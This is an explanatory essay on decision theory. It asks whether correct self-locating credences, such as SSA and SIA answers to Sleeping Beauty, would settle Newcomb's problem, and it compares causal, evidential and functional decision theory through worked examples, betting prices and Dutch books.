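# Do correct self-locating probabilities settle Newcomb-type decisions?

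## Newcomb's problem and probabilities about who and where you are

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent faces two boxes, which a predictor has already filled based on a forecast of what the agent will do. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Philosophers still disagree about what the agent should choose.

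Some of the later literature connects Newcomb's problem to the question of what an agent should believe when it may know everything about the world except which person it is or what moment it is. Philosophers disagree about these self-locating probabilities too. If settling them also settled the choice, an agent could find the right probability for each position it might be in and work out the right act from those probabilities. Whether that works depends on what else goes into a decision, so the parts of a decision need defining first.

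### The boxes and three verdicts

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is almost always right. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already made its forecast and either filled the opaque box or left it empty.

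| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several formulations. In David Lewis's, the agent divides its credence (its degree of belief) among "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act is its average utility across these hypotheses, weighted by credence. Nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is already in the box, so the agent's credence p that it is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes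 whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the expected outcome conditional on performing them, which here depends heavily on the agent's confidence in the predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calculates the expected payoffs for an agent who is 95% confident that the forecast is correct (in pounds, but the numbers are the same). Conditional on one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.95, so the expected payoff is 950,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is there with probability 0.05, so the expected payoff is 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, the two acts have equal expected payoffs at an accuracy of 50.05%, so EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor is more accurate than that.

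The third verdict concerns policies instead of acts. A policy gives a probability to each available act, and the agent follows it wherever it faces the choice. The ex ante optimal policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, time before it faced the boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the value of each policy for a predictor with only 75% accuracy. The ex ante optimal policy is to one-box, which is worth $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

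"Ex ante optimal policy" can be defined evidentially or causally. Cooper and colleagues compute a policy's value by conditioning on it, as an evidential theorist would. A causal theorist could instead ask what adopting the policy would cause, and then the answer depends on when the agent adopts it. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, no policy adopted later can influence the forecast, so a CDT agent would commit to two-boxing even well in advance. From here on, "ex ante optimal policy" means the policy with the highest expected utility, conditional on the policy, as judged before the agent enters the situation.

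### A world plus a position in it

An ordinary hypothesis is about what the world is like, for example that the box is full or that the coin landed heads. A self-locating hypothesis specifies both a world and a position in it. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about that position, given a description of the whole world.

Lewis's example of the two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reproduces, shows that the second component adds something. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, even though there is no further fact about the world for him to learn. The usual way to represent this formally is with a "centred world", a triple of a world, a time and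 an individual. The gods are certain of the world but unsure of the individual.

Lewis thought that assigning probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of plain worlds would change decision theory "very little". He later acknowledged in a footnote that more work is needed. The usual rule for learning is conditionalization: after learning E, an agent's new credence in any claim should equal its old credence in that claim given E. Under this rule, a certainty stays a certainty forever. That is fine for beliefs about the atomic number of lead but not for the belief that "it is not yet noon", which becomes false as time passes. An agent with self-locating beliefs therefore needs a further rule for updating over time, and the proposed rules disagree even in very small examples.

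### Sleeping Beauty

The smallest and standard example is Sleeping Beauty, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. On Sunday researchers explain the experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday, then put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. They also toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday; if it lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

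She could be in any of three positions: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga argued that her credence in heads should be 1/3, because all three positions should have equal credence. If she learned that the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would be subjectively the same to her, in the same world, so she should think them equally likely. The two tails positions therefore have equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and 1/2 is the right credence that a fair coin still to be tossed will land heads. Heads-and-Monday therefore has the same credence as tails-and-Monday. Lewis replied that her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday, because she knew all along that she would wake and so has learned nothing relevant to the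 coin.

Behind each answer stands a general rule. The first is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). The agent keeps its prior probabilities over worlds and reasons, within each world, as though it were a random member of some group of observers, its "reference class". The second is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which, as Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, puts it, an observer reasons as if selected at random from all the observers it might possibly be. (Some authors, Nick Bostrom among them, use the name for one component of this rule and call the whole thing SIA plus SSA.)

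Both can be expressed as a weight for each world. Let n be the number of observers in the world who have exactly the agent's evidence, and N the number in that world who are in the reference class. Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday count as two observers here.

SIA: weight of a world = prior × n

SSA: weight of a world = prior × n / N

The agent rescales the weights to sum to one, then divides each world's share equally among the n positions in it. Armstrong takes Beauty's reference class to be her wakings during the experiment. Under SSA, the heads world then has weight 1/2 × 1/1 and the tails world 1/2 × 2/2, so they are equally likely. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, so tails is twice as likely.

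| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

"Thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" give it 1/2. Beauty's probability that it is Monday is 3/4 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA.

### Reference classes and two kinds of halfer

N appears only in the SSA formula, so only SSA requires a decision about who belongs in the class. The choice of class doesn't affect the SIA probabilities, provided the class includes every position the agent might be in.

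The choice of reference class makes a large difference for SSA, which gives the halfer's 1/2 in the table only if the class is suitably narrow. Suppose the class also includes Beauty on Sunday, before the experiment, and on Wednesday, after it. On neither day could she mistake her situation for a waking during the experiment. The heads world then has three members, one of whom has the evidence Beauty has on waking, and the tails world has four, two of whom have it. The weights are 1/2 × 1/3 and 1/2 × 2/4, so heads gets 2/5. Adding a thousand bystanders to the class in each world lowers the probability of heads to almost exactly 1/3.

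The minimal reference class is the narrowest and contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence. Then n and N are equal in every world where anyone has that evidence, so the fraction is always 1 and these worlds keep the ratios they had in the prior. The LessWrong essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes the resulting rule as updating only by ruling out worlds in which nobody makes the observation. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) calls the same procedure the "Halfer Rule".

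The two classes, all of Beauty's wakings or only the ones with her present evidence, agree when she wakes. They part when someone tells her that it is Monday. With the wider class, the heads world still has one member, who has this evidence. The tails world has two, of whom only one has it. The weights are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 1/2, and heads rises to 2/3. This is Lewis's own view, and a Lewisian halfer gets there by ordinary conditionalization on the table above: 1/2 divided by 1/2 + 1/4. With the minimal class both worlds contain somebody who has just learned that it is Monday, neither drops out, and heads stays at 1/2. Someone who gives heads 1/2 both before and after the news is a double halfer. (The thirder also ends at 1/2 on hearing that it is Monday, having come up from 1/3.)

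A double halfer therefore does not conditionalize on "it is Monday" in the ordinary way. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006), who proposed a "hybrid" model of this type, holds that the violation of conditionalization is only apparent once we account for how self-locating evidence changes from moment to moment. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) describes a rarer type, the "steadfast" halfer, who wakes up certain that it is Monday and so has nothing new to update on.

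Conitzer's example shows the difference between the reference classes without changing the number of wakings. Researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, showing her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She cannot tell which coin she is looking at. Suppose she sees heads and is asked how likely it is that the two coins match. Her evidence excludes only the world with two tails. On the Halfer Rule, the other three worlds are equally likely and the coins match in only one of them, so her answer is 1/3. With both wakings in the reference class, the double-heads world has weight 1/4 × 2/2 and each mixed world has weight 1/4 × 1/2, so her answer is 1/2. SIA also gives 1/2. Conitzer regards 1/3 as untenable because Beauty would give the same answer after seeing tails, and so could foresee on Sunday that she would come to answer 1/3.

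None of this has produced agreement. Ackermans (2026) reports in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions are thirder, though both kinds of halfer position still have defenders. In Ackermans's own argument, Beauty has a lucid dream before each possible waking, including on the Tuesday she would sleep through if the coin landed heads. During the dream, her credence in heads is 1/2, and it is possible for all she knows that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Waking rules out that possibility, so conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads below 1/2.

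### What goes into the choice

Suppose, though, that somebody did find the correct rule. An agent still has to get from credences to an act, and both CDT and EDT do this with a sum of the same shape:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ if A) × U(A and Hᵢ)

Each Hᵢ is a self-locating hypothesis. It specifies a world and the agent's position in it, in enough detail that Hᵢ and the act A together determine everything the agent cares about. Each term in the sum is the probability of Hᵢ if the agent does A, multiplied by how good things are if Hᵢ is true and the agent does A. The sum has four inputs.

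One input is the credence P, which depends on the choice between SSA and SIA and on the reference class. It is the only input that a solution to Sleeping Beauty would supply. Cooper and colleagues allow P to vary with the policy the agent expects to follow. In Sleeping Beauty, P does not vary in this way because the coin alone determines how often Beauty wakes.

A decision also depends on a rule for what an act changes, which determines how to read the "if" in P(H if A). For EDT, P(H if A) is the ordinary conditional probability of H given A. For CDT, it is a causal probability, which is simply P(H) when H is outside the agent's causal reach. The agent's position can matter a good deal under CDT because the same act may have different effects at different positions, as it would if the agent might be a simulation inside the predictor. Other writers look for a reading between these two. On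 one such view, the agent in effect chooses an abstract fact about what its decision procedure outputs, and both its act and the predictor's forecast depend on that fact. "Acausal influence" is the usual name for a non-causal dependence on one's choice.

The utilities U are a third input. They raise no special difficulty in ordinary problems, but an agent with copies, or with wakings it will forget, must decide how much to count gains to its copies or to itself at other wakings. Armstrong remarks that it is not obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three.

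The last input is the standpoint from which the agent chooses. The agent can pick the best act using its current credences, updated on everything it has observed. Or it can pick the best policy using its prior and follow that policy, which is called updateless choice. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing about the opaque box before choosing, so EDT leads to one-boxing from either standpoint. When the agent gets evidence before choosing, the two standpoints can lead to different choices.

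The question is whether the act with the highest expected utility ever changes when P stays fixed but the reading of "if", the value placed on copies, or the standpoint varies. P is assumed to be correct, meaning that the agent assigns the right probability to every world and every position in it. A single case in which the best act changes is enough for a yes. Armstrong's view is that Beauty's choice between SSA and SIA does not by itself determine what she should do when offered a bet.

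## Why agreed probabilities leave Newcomb's problem open

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent knows who, where and when it is. It is standing in front of the boxes today, and nobody has made any copies of it, so it has no self-locating question left to answer. The only relevant thing it doesn't know is what the opaque box contains. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can agree on every probability relevant to its contents and still choose differently.

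### One table of probabilities, two choices

Suppose the agent is undecided and gives each act probability 1/2. It also thinks that the forecast is right with probability 0.95, whichever act it performs. These are its probabilities for act and contents together:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Take both boxes | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The EDT and CDT agents agree on every number in the table but use the numbers differently. An EDT agent evaluates each act using only that act's row. The box is full with probability 0.475/0.5 = 0.95 in the one-boxing row and 0.05 in the two-boxing row, so one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. A CDT agent adds up the columns. The box is full with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

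Revising the credence that the box is full doesn't settle the problem either. If the agent comes to think it will two-box with probability 0.9, that credence drops to 0.14, and the expected values under CDT drop to $140,000 for one-boxing and $141,000 for two-boxing. The gap is $1,000 for every credence p. Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. For a predictor with accuracy R, the difference is 2R − 1, which gives the threshold of 0.5005.

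Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories with the same probability function. K stands for the factors the act doesn't causally influence ("upstream" factors) and C for the ones it does ("downstream" factors):

EDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

The formulas differ only in whether the weight on K is conditional on the act. A causal theorist therefore has no need to doubt the predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that the agent's own probability of a correct forecast, given either act, equals the predictor's known accuracy. He still argues for taking both boxes in every realistic version of the problem. (His exception is a near-perfect predictor that simulates the agent.)

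### What CDT adds to the table

The usual argument for two-boxing is that it is $1,000 better whether the box is full or empty. Arguments of this form can go wrong. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had more fun if she didn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. For such an argument to work, EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires them to be causally independent, so defenders of each theory can accuse the other side of the student's mistake.

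The table doesn't show whether the box's contents are causally independent of the choice. If the predictor were replaced with a machine that fills the box just after the agent chooses and matches the choice 95% of the time, the table would stay the same. But a CDT agent would then take one box, because its choice would affect what goes in. Spohn (2012) remarks in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that nobody has ever doubted that one-boxing would be right if the choice caused the forecast.

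Causal theorists supply the missing information with counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares the main versions. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ_O P(if the agent did A, O would result) × V(O)

where V(O) is the value of the outcome O. Lewis's average over dependency hypotheses, in the same notation, is Σ_K P(K) × V(A and K). Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Under one of them, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. Under the other, one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000. With the late-acting machine the hypotheses are different. If the machine works, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $1,000.

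Gallow proves that Gibbard and Harper's formula agrees with Lewis's when there is always a fact about what each act would lead to. Lewis's is more general. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if you win a coin toss, and there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero, the same as declining it. Lewis avoids this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify what the chances would be.

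Counterfactuals also need a rule about what to hold fixed. Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that causal theorists usually imagine a world that matches the actual one until just before the act, then departs from it just enough for the agent to act differently. So yesterday's forecast stays the same. But in ordinary speech someone might well say "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it", and on that reading Gibbard and Harper's formula favors one-boxing.

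Newcomb's problem would remain open even if everyone also agreed on the dependency hypotheses. An EDT agent can have the same credence in each hypothesis as a CDT agent, but it will still weight them by P(K | A), because one-boxing is evidence for the hypothesis that the opaque box contains the million.

There is a simple argument for each weighting. In the textbook chapter's example, a friend has seen inside the box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so an EDT agent goes against advice it already knows she would give. On the other side, Isaacs and Levinstein point out that someone working out how much they would get from doing A has reason to consider only worlds in which they do A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | A).

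### The smoking lesion

If probabilities and payoffs were enough to settle a decision, two problems that shared them should get the same answer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives a version of Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem that is nearly a copy of Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

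Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The probability of escaping cancer is then 0.99 given refraining and 0.01 given smoking. With a 99% accurate predictor, the probability that the box is full is likewise 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Under EDT, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000. Under CDT, smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining, whatever the agent's credence that it has the lesion. Yet many people who would take one box think it silly to give up smoking here. If they are right about both cases, the act must relate differently to the lesion than to the forecast.

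Yudkowsky and Soares look for that difference in what a CDT agent would commit to. Before the predictor made its forecast, the agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would turn down a commitment not to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion. This shows a causal difference between the cases, but at an earlier time than the choice. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that the agent can affect neither the forecast nor the lesion once it has to choose.

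EDT's defenders often deny that the probabilities match. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to smoke, and an agent can notice that it wants to. The craving is already evidence of the lesion, and among people who have the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to get cancer than those who refrain. An EDT agent that has noticed its craving will therefore smoke. This argument, known as the "tickle defence", works only if the agent can detect whatever the lesion does to its choice. If the influence is hidden, smoking is still evidence of the lesion, and an EDT agent still refrains.

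The defence may also undermine the case for one-boxing. Spohn describes how Ellery Eells applied it to Newcomb's problem, arguing that any common cause of the forecast and the act has to work through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows what these are, it learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, and even an EDT agent takes both boxes. Neal rules this out by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including an initial inclination towards one box, should change its probability that the forecast is correct given its act. An EDT agent can then consistently smoke and take one box, but the two problems no longer have the same probabilities once the agent has taken account of its own beliefs and desires.

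### The deterministic twin

The best case for acausal influence comes from replacing the predictor with a copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. If the two are copies of one deterministic program and receive identical inputs, they cannot make different choices.

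A CDT agent defects. If she is 99% confident that her twin will defect, she values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. Believers in acausal influence reply that $10,000 is a strange value for cooperating, since she is certain that her twin will cooperate if she does, and she will then get $1,000,000. They add that the outcome that makes defecting look attractive, in which she defects alone, cannot happen. She can be sure that her twin is doing whatever she decides to do, which for practical purposes looks a lot like control.

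A CDT agent who cares only about herself has the same reason to defect even if she doesn't know which twin she is. The payoffs are symmetrical, so defecting gains her $1,000 in either position, and her expected gain is $1,000 whatever credence she gives to each.

Causal theorists reply that her choice is excellent evidence about her twin's but has no effect in the other room. Neal, for example, thinks that defecting is the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma between self-interested players. Causal theorists also have an answer to the complaint about impossible outcomes. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature rule out every act that the agent doesn't perform, so anyone who compares two acts is considering at least one impossibility. The small departure from actual history that Kment describes can make sense of this comparison, and a departure in one room doesn't change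 the other.

This answer has awkward consequences in a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, which involves neither a twin nor a predictor. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the agent will not raise its arm. Raising the arm wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. An agent who is certain of determinism knows that P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so it is certain to lose $1 if it raises the arm and to win $1 if it does not. But nobody can causally influence the past, so CDT values raising the arm $9 more than keeping it down, whatever the agent's credence in P.

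Kment thinks CDT gets this case wrong, although he rejects EDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem. On his own theory, the agent uses EDT to evaluate its options on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. It then averages the results, weighted by its credence in each assumption. His theory gives the same answer as CDT in only some versions of Newcomb's problem.

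### Choosing what an algorithm outputs

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to rely on evidence alone, because that leads to giving up smoking in the lesion case. In their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and considers what would happen if that function gave one output or another. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because both answers depend on the same fact of arithmetic. The twins compute the same function, and so, more or less, does an accurate model of the agent in a predictor's head, but the lesion doesn't.

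| | Newcomb's problem | Deterministic twin | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (no tickle defence) | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Isaacs and Levinstein observe that FDT's formula looks just like CDT's. The two differ only in which factors count as upstream. The forecast is upstream of the physical act of reaching for a box, but in FDT it is downstream of the decision procedure's output.

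It is hard to tell whether something depends on the agent's decision function or is merely correlated with it. In Neal's realistic scenarios, the predictor might measure the agent's head size and look up the agent's age and school grades. Such a predictor could easily be accurate enough for an EDT agent to take one box. But it doesn't obviously contain a model of the agent's reasoning, and in that respect it seems closer to the lesion than to the twin. If so, an FDT agent could one-box with one predictor and two-box with another that is equally accurate.

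Spohn argues for one-boxing without introducing a new kind of dependence. He compares three cases. If smoking causes cancer, one should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, one may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person would be better off without the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third case, because the agent's whole decision situation, including its beliefs, desires and resulting intention, causes both the act and the forecast. Deciding on one box therefore helps cause the predictor to fill it.

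The timing is a problem because the agent seems to decide only after the forecast. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach quite a different conclusion.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

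One-boxers also point out that they end up with more money, an argument that seems to need no theory of influence. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two agents who face the boxes every month and forget each round afterwards. Eva takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Casey takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. According to the argument, the best explanation is that Eva is choosing rationally and Casey isn't.

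In Wells's rebuttal, an observer instead puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. One-boxers again end up much richer, but here nobody should copy them. Even an EDT agent takes both boxes, because it already knows its own eye color and its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. The blue-eyed do well because the observer gives them better opportunities, and they would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks better opportunities also explain Eva's wealth.

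Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison with eye color. They would say that an agent can't change its eyes, but the predictor responds to what the agent will choose, so the agent need only predictably take one box to get the million. A causal theorist will answer that by the time the agent chooses, the forecast is as far beyond its control as its eye color. This is the original disagreement about influence, and the agents' bank balances don't resolve it.

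EDT agents also don't always end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a fair coin land and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has correctly predicted the player's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Any sensible player announces "Up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent announces "Down", which reveals how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42 units over the whole game. A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT announces "Up" either way, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and the player averages 127. Most of that comes from a single payoff of 400 on heads. If that payoff were below 60, the EDT agent would earn more on average, although neither player would have any reason to choose differently. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders cannot coherently argue for it on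 the grounds that its followers end up richer.

### Dr. Evil, and a credence that does much of the work

A self-locating credence has much more influence in a story from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force says it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of the base and has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If Dup does what would count as surrendering, the Force will treat him well, but otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

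Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think it just as likely that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. Elga generalizes the step he took with Beauty's two tails wakings to the principle that subjectively indistinguishable positions in the same world deserve equal credence. To defend this principle, he considers a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads 10%, and he should still do so if he learns that he is Al. More controversially, Elga says Al should also give heads 10% if he learns that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate. These figures are consistent only if, on waking, Al gives 5% to each of the two heads positions and 45% to each of the two tails positions, which makes it 50% likely that he is Al.

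In the controversial step, Elga imagines that the coin toss determines which of the two the researchers allow to wake. Whoever wakes knew in advance that somebody would wake feeling just like this, so he has learned nothing about the coin. Weatherson (2005) objects to the principle in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, arguing that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk and tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical situations.

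If Elga is right, Dr. Evil's choice is easy to work out. Let q be his credence that he is Dup, L his loss from surrendering if he is the real Dr. Evil, and T how much worse torture is than good treatment. He should surrender if q × T is greater than (1 − q) × L. If T is five times L, he should surrender whenever q is above 1/6, so he should surrender at q = 1/2 but not if he is certain that he is Dr. Evil.

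Adding more copies can reverse the decision. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him and facing torture if it surrenders. With 98 of them, he should be 98% confident that he is one of the brains, and should hold out. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, which it would torture if they didn't surrender. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

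The credence can settle Dr. Evil's choice because of how the story is set up. Whether he is the original or the duplicate, his action has an ordinary causal effect on what happens to him, and that effect differs between the two positions. His own fate doesn't depend on what the other one does, so it doesn't matter whether he can influence the other's choice, and CDT and EDT agree. The duplicate certainly exists, so SSA and SIA both give 1/2 too. The story also specifies that he fears torture more than he wants his plans to succeed, and that he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. Even so, the verdict depends on his choosing after he has read the message. Before he read it, he was sure that he was Dr. Evil and would have wanted to commit himself never to surrender.

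## How credence and decision rule combine in Sleeping Beauty bets

Dr. Evil's credence could settle his choice because his fate didn't depend on what the other man did. But if Beauty bets during the experiment and the coin lands tails, she bets on both Monday and Tuesday, and both results count toward her total. She can expect to bet the same way both times because she will have the same evidence and preferences. So even if she knows the right credence in tails, she still has to decide whether a bet she accepts now counts once or twice.

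### Four prices for one coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She cares only about her total winnings from the experiment. On heads she gets one offer, and buying loses her £x. On tails she gets two offers, and each purchase gains her £(1 − x). Let t be her credence in tails when she wakes.

Under CDT, buying now has no effect on what she does at the other waking. Whatever she gains or loses there is the same whether or not she buys now, so it drops out of the comparison:

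Value of buying (CDT) = t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x = t − x

She should buy at any price below t, which is 1/2 for a halfer and 2/3 for a thirder.

Under EDT, buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking, if there is one. If she is certain that her choices match, she compares two coupons on tails with none:

Value of buying (EDT) = 2t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x

This is zero when x = 2t/(1 + t), which is 2/3 for a halfer and 4/5 for a thirder.

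| Highest acceptable price | Halfing (tails 1/2) | Thirding (tails 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

If Beauty buys at 65p and refuses at 70p, she could be a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. Her credence alone doesn't determine what she will do either. At 75p, a thirder who follows EDT will buy and one who follows CDT will refuse, even though they agree about the coin and the day.

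We can compare the prices against the ex ante optimal policy, which has the highest expected value on Sunday. Always buying at price x has an expected value of 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x, or 1 − 3x/2, so the best policy is to buy at any price below 2/3. At 60p, the CDT halfer refuses and misses an average gain of 10p per experiment. At 75p, the EDT thirder buys and loses 12.5p on average.

The EDT prices also assume that Beauty's choices match perfectly. Suppose instead that buying now raises her probability of buying at the other waking by d, between 0 and 1. Then buying now counts as buying 1 + d coupons if the coin lands tails, and her highest price is t(1 + d)/(1 + td). If d is 1/2, the EDT halfer pays up to 60p and the EDT thirder up to 75p. Her highest price therefore depends on how closely she thinks her choices match, as well as on her credence and her decision rule.

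### Bets that guarantee a loss

Philosophers have tried to use Dutch books to rule out some of these combinations as irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, adds that the agent must know how the betting works. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely might pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, or for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. A bookie who knows tomorrow's weather can always sell the losing ticket, but this exploits the buyer's ignorance and doesn't show that anything is wrong with the buyer's credence.

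This rule is easy to break by accident with Beauty. Suppose a bookie sells a thirder a Sunday bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday he offers her one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If she takes both, she loses $5 however the coin lands. But if she knows that he offers the second bet only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses. If he also offers the bet on Tuesday, she takes it twice on tails and finishes $5 ahead.

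Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offers a Dutch book in favor of thirding that avoids this problem. His bookie sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and forgets what she forgets, so he has to offer the same bet at every waking, and she learns nothing new from the offer. On the Sunday bet, Beauty loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. On each waking bet, she wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She ends up losing $5 either way, since −15 + 10 = −5 on heads and 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT considers every one of these bets fair, so she will take them all if a few cents are added to each.

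A halfer who follows EDT declines the waking bet. If she accepted it, she would expect to accept it twice on tails, so she values accepting at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. Frank Arntzenius made this point in 2002, before Hitchcock published.

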